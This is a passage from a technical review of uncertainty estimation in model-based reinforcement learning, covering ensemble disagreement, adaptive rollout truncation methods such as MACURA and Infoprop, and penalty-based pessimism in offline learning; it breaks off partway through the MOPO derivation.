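Training pulls every network in an ensemble towards the same recorded outcomes, so their predictions converge where data is plentiful. Far from the data, each network's predictions depend largely on its initial weights and the order in which it saw the data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, by Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), illustrates this with a pendulum, whose state is just two numbers, so errors are easy to map. They trained an ensemble on data that traced a spiral through the possible states. Both the true error and the disagreement between networks were low near the spiral and higher away from it.

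Measuring disagreement between models doesn't involve comparing a new input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs only if the networks respond differently to them. Highly correlated networks disagree little even when their shared prediction is wrong.

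Networks sometimes agree by luck, but this is less likely with more of them. If independent predictions scatter with a standard deviation of 1, two of them fall within 0.2 of each other about 11% of the time, while five all fall that close together roughly once in 10,000 tries. Extra networks help much less when their errors have a common cause.

One such cause is that the networks are all too simple for the true dynamics. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) call this *model inadequacy* in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*. They fitted networks to 5,000 points on the curve y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x. An ensemble of large networks followed the curve, and its members diverged outside the range of the data, as intended. Smaller networks missed parts of the curve within that range, and their disagreement did not reliably flag these errors. Their learned variance did,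 because a network that can't follow the curve lowers its loss by predicting a wider spread there.

Abbas and colleagues then tried both signals on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Their agent used value expansion with a model that had only four hidden units, and gave less weight to rollout lengths at which the model was uncertain. Using learned variance to measure uncertainty, it learned faster than an agent without a model. With ensemble variance it did about as well early on, but then its performance collapsed, presumably because the networks had converged on similar wrong answers. As training went on, ensemble variance became a worse indicator of the true error, while learned variance became a better one. The two combined tracked the error best throughout.

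Acrobot has no randomness, so the "aleatoric" part of the variance must have come from the network's own limits. *Position* (2025), a paper on gaps in epistemic uncertainty estimates, reports the same problem on a synthetic task with almost no noise, where systematic bias in the networks inflated the aleatoric estimate and left the epistemic one too low. An agent that ignores the predicted variance as randomness therefore loses a useful warning, but one that heeds the total also becomes too cautious on gravel, where its model may be good.

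An ensemble that varies only the randomness in training also misses the uncertainty that comes from which data the agent collected. That may be a smaller problem, since *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separated the two sources and found that training randomness appeared to account for most of the uncertainty. This would explain why plain ensembles often work well.

Larger networks reduce some inadequacy, but they may also disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty estimates collapsed as networks grew, from simple ones up to modern image classifiers. His explanation is that a wide network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so two wide networks make similar predictions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part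 that ensembles can detect and a part they can't, and finds that the detectable *share* grows with scale. Both results can hold if disagreement shrinks, but more slowly than the remaining error. Neither result comes from dynamics models, so how far they apply to a hopper is a guess.

### Measures of disagreement and their rivals

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement about a whole state as the average squared distance between each network's prediction and the ensemble mean. The hopper's state mixes metres, radians and velocities, so an agent should put these on a common scale first. Otherwise the largest numbers, usually the velocities, dominate the result.

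Another measure is the largest gap between any two networks' predictions, which is 0.2 m/s for the familiar hop and 2.6 m/s for the unfamiliar lean. A single outlying prediction can raise it sharply. It also tends to rise as the ensemble grows, because more networks tend to produce more extreme predictions, so a threshold chosen for five networks won't suit fifteen.

A third approach compares whole bell curves. Frauenknecht and colleagues average a *divergence*, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, over every pair of networks. They chose a version with an exact formula because the agent must compute it at every imagined step. For two curves with equal variance σ², it reduces to the squared gap between their means divided by 8σ². A gap of 0.2 m/s then scores 0.02 if the networks predict a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and 2 if they predict 0.05 m/s. This makes physical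 sense, since a small difference hardly matters on gravel but suggests a real gap in knowledge on a smooth floor. But any error in the predicted variances also affects the score.

Some methods, such as *Gaussian processes*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. A Gaussian process assumes how smooth the dynamics are and works out the range of functions that fit the data. Its uncertainty widens away from the data by construction, whereas an ensemble's widens only if its networks happen to extrapolate differently. Early model-based methods relied on Gaussian processes, but as Frauenknecht and colleagues recount, complex robots needed models with more capacity, and Gaussian processes scale poorly to large datasets. The uncertainty estimate is also only as good as the smoothness assumption, which foot contact violates.

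*Monte Carlo dropout* runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units on each run, and uses the spread of the answers as the measure of uncertainty. It needs only one trained network, but in the curve-fitting test by Abbas and colleagues it missed the same kind of error as the ensemble. *Randomized priors*, which add a fixed random network to each ensemble member so that the members differ more where data is scarce, also missed it.

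The most direct alternative is to measure how far a prediction lies from the training data. *SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) does this by finding the recorded transitions nearest to the imagined state, action and next state taken together. Because it includes the next state, this method can catch some errors that all the models share. Suppose all five networks predict 1.0 m/s in a familiar situation where the recorded speeds were close to 2.0. Disagreement is zero, but no nearby record contains a speed of 1.0, so the distance is large. Qiao and colleagues found their estimate more accurate than the usual ensemble measures on standard offline datasets.

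A distance-based warning flags every extrapolation, even a correct one, and it depends on how distance is measured. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that straight-line distance is usually a bad choice. Two photographs of a robot can differ in thousands of pixels because the light changed, and two nearly identical hopper states can differ in whether the foot is touching the ground. The paper instead measures distance in a learned representation of the dynamics, which requires trusting another learned model.

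### Tests against the true error

Researchers can check a warning signal in a simulator because they can look up what would really have happened. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked six such signals on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained ensembles on datasets of recorded behavior that ranged from random to expert.

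Their first test applied each ensemble to datasets collected by other policies. In the second, which was closer to what goes wrong in practice, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty for uncertainty and picked the five that the model overrated most. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the real simulator to see the true next state. This gave the one-step error at the states and actions where a policy exploits the model.

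The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the squared error. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the predictions in the same order as their errors, and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Total variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
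| Largest pairwise gap | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One network against the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

Of the last two measures, one compares the probabilities that different networks assign, and the other compares one network's bell curve with that of all the others combined. Both did badly, and Lu and colleagues suspect that these measures depend too much on the exact shape of each predicted curve. That is a reason for some caution about divergences in general, though Lu and colleagues didn't test the one that Frauenknecht and colleagues later proposed.

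The other four measures worked about equally well, including the largest predicted variance, which doesn't use disagreement. These simulators are deterministic, so the predicted variance can hardly have reflected real randomness. It probably reflected how well each network fitted the data, as on Acrobot. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found something similar in classifiers. Once it accounted for the uncertainty of the single networks, their disagreement was no higher on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

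On HalfCheetah, the best correlation fell from 0.82 on other data to 0.61 on the exploited model. The lower figure is more relevant because an agent most needs the warning when its model is being exploited, although Hopper showed no such fall. Linear correlations, which also reflect whether a measure grows in proportion to the error, were lower still, ranging from 0.52 to 0.64 for the total standard deviation.

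Lu and colleagues also noticed that error didn't always climb steadily along a rollout, but often spiked, after which the model could return to realistic states. They tested how well each measure detected these spikes. For the largest 1% of errors, the total standard deviation was higher at a random spike than at a random ordinary step 93% of the time. But because there are 99 ordinary steps for every spike, the average precision (roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over different thresholds) was only 0.25. Random alarms would score 0.01, so the signal is informative, but stopping a rollout at every alarm would mostly stop good ones.

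The measures detected large errors better than they detected distance from the data. For the top 10% of cases, the 93% figure becomes 90% for errors and 79% for distance. So the networks' predictions sometimes agreed even far from the data, and Lu and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions of this kind may be part of why learned models help. An agent that relied only on distance would discard these predictions. The best number of networks varied with the robot, the data and the measure.

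*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) attaches five small prediction heads to one recurrent network, so the predictors share most of their parts, and penalizes a policy where the heads disagree. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the released model on ten 20-second recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot.

Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step rollouts. It ranked them better than a plain step count at every horizon from eight steps up, though a step count could also rank errors well because error tends to grow along a rollout. Disagreement also did better than the step count in ensembles that Singh trained and tested on separate recordings.

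The disagreement was far too small. After a single step from a true state, the error was 8.3 times as large. A correctly sized bell curve should contain 68% of outcomes within one standard deviation, but the models' curve contained 16% after one step and 4.6% after 100 steps.

Singh traced the shortfall to several causes. One was that each of the five members shared 89% of its parameters with the others, so the heads could differ only in what they predicted from the shared network's output. The spread of fully separate networks was closer to their actual error. Their squared error after one step was 2.6 times what their spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for comparable ensembles with a shared network. However, this comparison rests on four stretches of data, and the separate networks had more parameters.

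The rollout procedure made the problem worse. At every step, the released code feeds the average prediction back to all five heads, which removes the differences between their predictions before the next step. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still less than half the roughly 68% expected from calibrated Gaussian predictions.

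The training loss was also flawed. The code drew a random value from the predicted bell curve and penalized its squared distance from the truth, which averages (μ − y)² + σ². Unlike the loss given earlier, this is smallest when σ is zero, however random the environment is. The predicted variances therefore collapsed toward zero and no longer provided the signal that had worked so well for Abbas and colleagues.

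Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so it is unknown how much the mismatch would hurt an actual agent. A constant error in scale might not matter much for a penalty, because tuning the penalty's weight can compensate. It matters more for a trusted region with a threshold κ, because the agent can work out from a good ranking which predictions to drop first, but not how many to drop. The mismatch in Singh's study also grew with the horizon, so no single correction would fix it.

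Even separate networks can give a poor signal if they each predict a bell curve and the real outcomes don't fit one. When a foot may or may not catch the ground, the next state has two likely values, and a bell curve centres on an average that may never occur. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the bell curves with seven networks that each turn random noise into varied possible outcomes, and gave imagined transitions less weight where the total spread was high. On a running humanoid, confidence in these models rose as data accumulated, while confidence in otherwise identical bell-curve models stayed nearly flat and the policy learned less well. Rising confidence doesn't prove that a model is accurate, but a signal that barely changes as the model learns is a poor measure of what it has yet to learn.

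All these tests used measured states. Latent world models add further problems. In one family of them, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.68 under the task's own policy and 0.03 under random actions.

### Ensembles that help without a warning

MBPO does better with an ensemble than with a single model, even though it doesn't use the disagreement among its networks. So even if ensemble methods often beat single-model methods, that doesn't by itself show that disagreement reveals where the models are wrong.

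*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) offers an explanation. In its experiments with MBPO on a simulated humanoid, an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks led to a much better policy than one deterministic network, although their prediction errors were similar. The difference came from the value function, which was far smoother when trained on the ensemble's varied and noisy predictions. With a smoother value function, a wrong prediction causes a smaller error in the estimated value. If the model puts the torso one centimetre too high, a value function that changes by 10 points per metre is off by 0.1 points, and one that changes by 1,000 points per metre is off by 10.

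If that is the main benefit, a single model should do as well once the value function is smooth. To test this, the researchers kept one deterministic network and trained the value function to change little under the worst small shift in the state that they could find. Across five simulated robots, this matched or beat the probabilistic ensemble. On the humanoid, it reached the same final performance with about 60% as many real steps, and on the two-legged walker it took 45 hours of computing instead of 60. Training with random shifts instead worked much less well. Smoothing the value function equally everywhere also helped little on the harder robots, probably because the function became too simple to represent the task.

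An agent can reduce the harm from model errors without knowing where they are. This is useful when the detector is poor, but a smooth value function doesn't show whether a hopper's next imagined step is unreliable. As the researchers acknowledge, using a single model also rules out methods that depend on ensemble disagreement, and detecting unreliable predictions would require a new way to estimate uncertainty from one network.

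## Can a rollout be stopped when it reaches unfamiliar ground?

An agent can check its model's uncertainty at every imagined step and end the rollout when it passes a threshold. On simulated robots, agents that do this have often learned faster than agents with fixed rollout lengths. On the hopper task, one method has kept rollouts realistic for up to 100 steps. But someone has to choose the threshold, and the uncertainty estimate comes from the same networks that make the predictions.

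Suppose the hopper agent branches one rollout from an ordinary hop, where its model stays accurate for 100 steps, and another from a stumble, where the model fails after two. A fixed length of ten steps misses 90 accurate predictions in the first rollout and includes eight inaccurate ones in the second. MBPO's schedules lengthen every branch together as training goes on, so they can't correct either mistake.

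### Weighting and filtering

Early methods changed how much each imagined step counted. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) addressed the need to tune value expansion's fixed depth for each task. Feinberg and colleagues had used 10 imagined steps for HalfCheetah but only 3 for Walker2d. The new method, STEVE, computes a target for every rollout length from zero up to a maximum. Its four dynamics models, four reward models and four value functions give 64 estimates for each length. STEVE then averages the targets, weighting each length by one over the variance of its estimates. If three lengths have variances of 1, 4 and 16, they get 76%, 19% and 5% of the weight.

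Buckman and colleagues tested STEVE on a toy problem with a chain of 100 states, using a model that jumped to a random state 10% of the time. Fixed-depth value expansion diverged, while STEVE reached the right values about twice as fast as learning without a model. On a simulated humanoid, STEVE moved nearly all the weight away from the model almost as soon as training began.

The expected squared error of a weighted average is its variance plus its squared bias. An ensemble gives an estimate of the variance, but Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate the bias and left it out. If all 64 estimates for one rollout length agree on a wrong value, that length gets the most weight.

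Making longer rollouts usable also doesn't guarantee much benefit. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* tested rollouts of 0 to 30 steps with both learned models and a perfect one. Adding a step usually helped below five steps, but the gains faded quickly after that.

*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020) filters the imagined data used to train a policy. Its algorithm, M2AC, runs many rollouts in parallel, ranks the predictions at each step by uncertainty, and keeps only the most certain ones. With a maximum of ten steps, the share it keeps falls from 45% at the first step to 5% at the tenth. With one-step rollouts, M2AC did about as well as MBPO. With longer rollouts, MBPO's returns fell rapidly, while M2AC's sometimes improved. On a noisy version of Walker2d, however, M2AC's returns also fell as rollouts got longer.

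M2AC can either end a rollout at the first rejected prediction or continue and keep any later predictions that pass. Continuing worked better, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the more varied data. Steps after a bad one can still be useful because this kind of training uses each transition separately, so a correct prediction from an odd state is still accurate training data for that state. This reasoning doesn't apply to a planner that adds up the rewards along a whole rollout, because one bad step makes the total unreliable.

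For ranking, the uncertainty estimate only has to put predictions in the right order, but the share of predictions kept is fixed in advance. M2AC therefore keeps the least bad predictions from a batch where all are bad, and discards more than half of a batch where all are good. It also measures uncertainty by comparing one network with the rest. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, that measure had almost no relation to the true error on HalfCheetah.

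### A trusted region

Frauenknecht and colleagues developed their pairwise divergence for MACURA, an algorithm that replaces the fixed share with a threshold, κ. They argue that it is more useful to ask where to trust a model than when, because a model is accurate only near its data. The agent trusts the model in states where the divergence between networks, under the current policy's actions, is below κ. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and continues until a prediction's divergence exceeds κ. The agent then discards that prediction and ends the rollout.

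MACURA sets κ from the rollouts themselves. After the first imagined step of each batch, it finds the divergence that 95% of the rollouts stay below. First steps start from recorded states, so this value is a rough upper limit on normal divergence for the current model. To get κ, MACURA averages the value over all batches so far and multiplies the average by a factor ξ, which the user tunes for each task. On the humanoid, κ started high and fell as the model improved. When Frauenknecht and colleagues held κ constant, learning became unstable.

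The theory behind MACURA is a version of the return bound for fixed policies, restricted to the trusted region. Let e be the largest total variation between the model and the environment *inside the region*, and let T be the last step before either the real or the imagined rollout leaves it. The real return up to that point is at least the imagined return minus

$$2 r_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t (t+1)\, e$$

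With a maximum reward of 1, γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and ten steps, the possible shortfall is about 1.04 out of a highest possible return of 9.56. This bound is useful, unlike the earlier bound of 198 on a return that can't exceed 100. Most of the improvement comes from counting only ten steps. The region matters because e is a worst case, so including a single state where the model is completely wrong would raise e to 1 and the possible shortfall to 104.

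The guarantee covers only the rewards before the rollout stops, not the value function's estimate of the rewards after that. The agent also can't observe when the real rollout would have left the region, so MACURA checks only the imagined one.

MACURA learned faster than MBPO and M2AC on most of the simulated robots, and often ended with a better policy than SAC. The threshold contributed to this, since replacing it with M2AC's ranking rule substantially reduced performance on the humanoid. Replacing MACURA's uncertainty measure with M2AC's made learning diverge. But MACURA also explored by adding random variation to its real actions, correlated from one step to the next, while the MBPO and M2AC agents acted without any. Removing this variation also greatly reduced MACURA's performance, so its lead over MBPO can't be attributed entirely to stopping rollouts.

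Small errors build up even inside the region, and a limit on each step can't detect this because every step in a long rollout can fall just below κ. MACURA therefore never lets a rollout run beyond ten steps, however certain each prediction looks.

### Separating the environment's noise from the model's

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) presents Infoprop, a method intended to remove the need for such a short cap. Infoprop changes both how a rollout moves from one state to the next and when it stops.

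MBPO and MACURA pick one network at random for each imagined step. Switching between networks that disagree adds randomness to the rollout beyond the environment's own. This extra randomness accumulates, so after many steps the imagined states spread out much further than real ones would. Infoprop treats the model's error as noise on the environment's next state, and at each step it estimates that state from the noisy prediction.

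First, it fuses the networks into one prediction. Each network i predicts a mean μ<sub>i</sub> and a variance σ<sub>i</sub>². With N networks, the fused variance and mean are

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Networks that predict a narrower distribution therefore get more weight. If all five networks predict a variance of 0.04, the fused variance is also 0.04. Infoprop does not divide it by five, as would be justified for five independent sensors, because the networks learned from overlapping data and their errors may be related.

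Second, it estimates the channel noise, σ<sub>Δ</sub>², as the average squared distance between the networks' means and the fused mean. This measures the networks' disagreement in the same units as the state.

Third, it draws a sample ŝ from one randomly chosen network and works out which environment state most likely lies behind it. The calculation is a *Kalman update*, a standard way of combining a prediction with a noisy measurement:

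$$K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = (1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2$$

K is the share of the sample's deviation that Infoprop attributes to the environment. The remaining variance, σ̃², measures the uncertainty about the environment's state once the sample is known. Infoprop draws the rollout's next state from a normal distribution with mean μ̃ and variance σ̃².

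Suppose the fused prediction for the hopper's forward speed is 1.0 m/s, the environment's variance is 0.04, and the sampled network gives 1.5 m/s.

| | Small model error | Large model error |
|---|---|---|
| Model-error variance | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Variance with ordinary sampling | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Share K attributed to the environment | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Inferred speed | 1.4 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| Variance left unresolved | 0.008 | 0.032 |

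Infoprop mostly accepts the sample when the model error is small and pulls it most of the way back to the fused prediction when the error is large. In both cases, the states it generates have a total variance of 0.04 over many draws, which matches the environment. In the first column, 0.032 of this comes from the samples and 0.008 from the final draw. In the second column, 0.008 comes from the samples and 0.032 from the final draw, and ordinary sampling would have made the hopper's speed look five times as variable as it really is.

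The unresolved variance also provides the warning signal. Infoprop converts it to *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\tilde\sigma^2) - \log_2 \delta$$

Here e is the mathematical constant and δ is how precisely the agent needs to know the state. If δ is 0.01 m/s, the two cases leave 5.2 and 6.2 bits unresolved. The difference is exactly one bit because one variance is four times the other. Summing the entropy over a rollout gives the total information lost about the path the environment would have taken.

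This all assumes that the fused prediction has no bias inside the trusted region and that the networks don't underestimate the environment's randomness. Another weakness of the formula is that the unresolved variance can never exceed the variance the networks predict, however much they disagree. Suppose each network predicts a variance of 0.005 but their means have a variance of 1. The unresolved variance is then just under 0.005, lower than in either column of the table, although the prediction is far worse. MACURA's divergence would be very large here. Infoprop's signal therefore works only if the networks predict wide distributions where they disagree.

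### One limit for each step and one for the whole rollout

Infoprop ends a rollout when it exceeds either of two limits. The first applies to each step and catches a sudden move into unfamiliar states, such as a stumble. The second applies to the sum over all steps so far and catches slow drift, when every step looks acceptable but the errors add up.

Both limits come from the recorded data. After each round of training, the agent makes one-step predictions from all its recorded states and actions and calculates the entropy of each. It sets the single-step limit at the 99th percentile, so a step fails if it loses more information than 99% of those predictions. The accumulated limit is 100 times the 1st percentile, so a whole rollout may lose roughly as much information as 100 of the model's most certain predictions. If those lose 0.5 bits each, the limit is 50 bits, which allows 50 steps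 at 1 bit per step or 10 steps at 5 bits. Infoprop applies both limits separately to each number in the state and ends the rollout as soon as any number exceeds either limit.

Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an agent on 120,000 real steps of Hopper and started rollouts from the recorded states. MBPO rollouts ran for 11 steps, MACURA rollouts for at most 10, and Infoprop rollouts for at most 100. For the last variable in the hopper's state, the MBPO rollouts spread widely, while the Infoprop rollouts stayed close to the real distribution despite their length. When all three methods could run for 100 steps, MACURA's rollouts were consistent at first but drifted later, as expected from a rule that checks only single steps.

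Infoprop's agent learned as well as or better than MACURA's on several simulated robots, and clearly better than MBPO's. It used longer rollouts on every robot except Ant, where the average length fell during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the Ant model overfitted its earliest data and then learned poorly from new data.

### When better data makes learning worse

On the simulated humanoid, Infoprop's agent became unstable towards the end of training. The value function's error rose sharply when returns fell, and Frauenknecht and colleagues think that the value function overfitted the imagined data and then lost some of its ability to learn. Bad rollouts don't seem to have been the cause, because the imagined states still matched the real ones and the rollouts became shorter when the policy changed abruptly, as they should.

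Experiments on Hopper varied the single-step limit. A stricter limit, at the 97th percentile, gave the most accurate data but unstable returns throughout training. A looser one, at the 99.99th percentile, gave steadier learning than the standard setting. Adding *layer normalization*, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, made learning stable even with the strict limit.

MACURA had shown the same pattern. Raising its factor ξ too far led to model exploitation, and lowering it too far made learning unstable, perhaps because the remaining data was too narrow. A stopping rule therefore changes the variety of the training data as well as its accuracy. Since the most accurate setting may not produce the best policy, an agent can't choose a threshold by rollout accuracy alone.

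One way to keep the variety is to let rollouts continue but give doubtful steps less influence. WIMLE, by Aghabozorgi and colleagues, gives each imagined transition a weight of 1/(σ + 1), where σ is the total spread of the predictions. Real transitions get a weight of 1. The weight falls slowly as the spread grows, from 0.94 at a spread of 0.06 to 0.50 at a spread of 0.99. WIMLE also limits rollouts to eight steps or fewer. It solved 8 of 14 tasks on a humanoid robot benchmark, against 5 for the better of two strong model-free methods, though its different kind of model probably contributed too.

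Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that positive weights leave the value function's ideal solution unchanged, so the weights don't distort learning. But they don't correct the model either. If the model predicts the wrong next state, the weighted target is also wrong, and the value function still approaches it, only more slowly.

### Eleven minutes on a real robot

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, tried Infoprop on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that has to balance while it drives. It can't steer directly, so it turns using the gyroscopic effect of its wheels and contact with the ground, both of which are hard to simulate. A small difference in torque can quickly lead to very different motion.

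The task was to drive around a fixed track as fast as possible. The learned model predicted only the robot's own motion, and the program calculated the track's position exactly from its known shape. Because the robot estimated its state from sensors, the model also took a short history of earlier estimates and actions as input. The robot sent data to a computing cluster, which retrained the model, improved the policy in many parallel rollouts, and sent the policy back.

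Training began with one minute of data from a person steering the robot with a joystick through an existing controller. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience, drove several laps in a row after seven to eight, and performed best after eleven. It averaged 0.5 m/s and peaked at 0.97 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s and 0.33 m/s for the existing controller. It learned to take fast corners by letting its wheel slip in a controlled way.

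This is good evidence that a policy trained on uncertainty-limited rollouts can work on hardware that is hard to model. It is weaker evidence about the stopping rule itself, because Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run on one track and didn't run MBPO or fixed-length rollouts on the same robot. Nobody had designed a controller for this race before, so the existing one was not a strong baseline.

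### Stopping rollouts while the model is learning

All the methods above use a finished model to train a policy or a value function. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, stop rollouts while they train the model itself. Many robot models are trained to predict a recorded sequence over many steps, using their own outputs as inputs. This makes them more robust to their own errors, but early in training the later predictions are so inaccurate that computing them wastes time and can spoil the training signal.

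Zymla and colleagues use a recurrent network with five prediction heads, the design that Singh tested on the ANYmal D robot. Training starts with a warm-up of 50 rounds of single-step prediction and 10 rounds of full 32-step rollouts. During the warm-up, they record how much the heads disagree two steps ahead and use that as the threshold. After the warm-up, each batch of rollouts runs for at least four steps and stops when the average disagreement reaches the threshold, so the rollouts get longer as the heads come to agree.

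They compared this with fixed lengths of 8 and 32 steps on about 6 million recorded transitions from ANYmal D. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the data. The last column is the number of rollout steps needed to match the accuracy of the 32-step version.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 32 | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
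| Fixed at 8 | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive version needed 72% fewer rollout steps than training at 32 steps and had the lowest error over long forecasts. Training at 8 steps gave the best short forecasts, but the resulting model's predictions got worse much faster beyond the lengths it had trained on. In one example, the robot's predicted posture had collapsed by step 96, while the adaptive model's prediction stayed realistic for all 160 steps.

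Zymla and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout as the uncertainty signal, with dropout rates of 10%, 40% and 80%. The rollouts lengthened during training only at 80%, and at the lower rates they stayed at the four-step minimum. Even at 80%, the model was less accurate than the ensemble version for the same amount of computing. Dropout therefore left two settings to tune instead of one.

In one test, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and replayed them in a new run that ignored disagreement, the uncertainty signal. The new model was just as accurate. The benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them at a suitable pace, and disagreement was a way to find that pace without trial and error. The rule also averages over a whole batch, so it treats a rollout that starts in a stumble the same as one that starts in a steady walk. Policies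 trained in the adaptive model did not clearly differ from those trained in the fixed-length one.

### Tuned thresholds and shared errors

Adaptive stopping can replace one hand-set number, the rollout length, with another, the threshold. This is largely true of MACURA, whose factor ξ needs tuning for each task. Infoprop improves on this by using the same percentiles and budget on all four robots in its main tests, although a different percentile would have made learning more stable on Hopper. On a physical robot, trying each extra value uses some of the real data that the model was supposed to save.

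A percentile is still easier to set than a rollout length, because the threshold adjusts to the model. If the networks' disagreement is a tenth of what it should be everywhere, the threshold is also a tenth as large, and the rollouts stop in the same places. The mismatch in scale that Singh found would therefore do little harm, as long as it stayed constant. But a percentile threshold only tests whether an imagined step is about as uncertain as the model's predictions on its own training data, and those predictions may be bad. On some Control Suite tasks, MBPO's model had errors of over 100% on the data it had trained on. A threshold at the 99th percentile of that model's uncertainty would still have accepted nearly all such predictions. Comparing the predictions with recordings held back from training would expose this failure, and an agent that learns online already has suitable data.

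The harder objection is that these methods estimate the model's error from its own networks' predictions. If all the networks agree on a wrong speed for the hopper, STEVE gives the estimate a high weight, MACURA places the state inside the trusted region, and Infoprop finds little model error to filter out. Infoprop assumes that predictions are unbiased. This holds, at best, inside the trusted region, but that region is defined by how much the networks disagree, which doesn't measure bias. Such mistakes matter more when other systems depend on the same boundary, as in the safety filters Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, which use Infoprop rollouts to decide which actions a robot may try.

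Online learning can correct a shared error that makes a bad action look good, because the policy tries the action. A shared error that makes a harmless action look bad can last much longer. If the networks all wrongly predict that a harmless lean ends in a fall, the policy avoids the lean, and the agent may never collect the data that would prove the prediction wrong. Rollouts won't stop there for uncertainty either, because the networks agree.

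## How does pessimism protect an agent that cannot collect new data?

Pessimism lowers the score of any behavior that the agent's data support poorly, so the agent mostly keeps to what it has evidence for. An offline agent needs this more than an online one, because it can't try a behavior, such as leaning a hopping robot backward, and find out that the robot falls. The usual method subtracts a penalty for model uncertainty from each predicted reward. If the penalty is large enough to account for the model's error everywhere, the policy will earn at least its penalized score in reality. No practical uncertainty estimate is known to meet that condition, and the size of the penalty is hard to set without testing policies in the real environment.

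### Errors that nothing corrects

Offline methods usually learn a value Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′). The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but the new policy chooses a′. If the dataset never contains a′ in state s′, no recorded outcome corrects Q(s′, a′), which may be far too high or too low. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest values, which are often overestimated, and the next round of training spreads the overestimates to earlier states. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) describes how values can grow without limit in this way while the policy's performance collapses.

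SAC, the model-free algorithm inside MBPO, can do far worse than imitation when it learns from a fixed dataset. In D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, a score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. On Hopper data from a half-trained policy, imitating the recorded actions scores 29, while SAC scores 0.8.

With a dynamics model, the agent can predict what a′ would lead to, but the policy may then exploit the model's errors instead. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies without a safeguard inside a model learned from a fixed dataset. The policies improved at first and did about as well as some model-free offline methods. But after a few hundred updates, their real returns on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d could fall quickly. An offline agent can't observe this fall, so it can't use it to decide when to stop training.

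### A penalty that covers the error

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) is MBPO with a penalty subtracted from the reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) worked out how large the penalty must be for the imagined return to be a safe estimate of the real return.

Take a fixed policy, and suppose that the model produces the first j transitions and the real environment produces the rest. With j = 0, the expected return is the real return η. As j grows, it approaches the return in the model, η̂. Going from j to j + 1 replaces a single real transition with a modeled one, and everything afterwards is still real. The effect of that replacement depends on

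$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{real}}[V(s')]$$

where V is the policy's true value function. Adding up the effects of all the replacements gives

$$\hat\eta - \eta = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G(\hat s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

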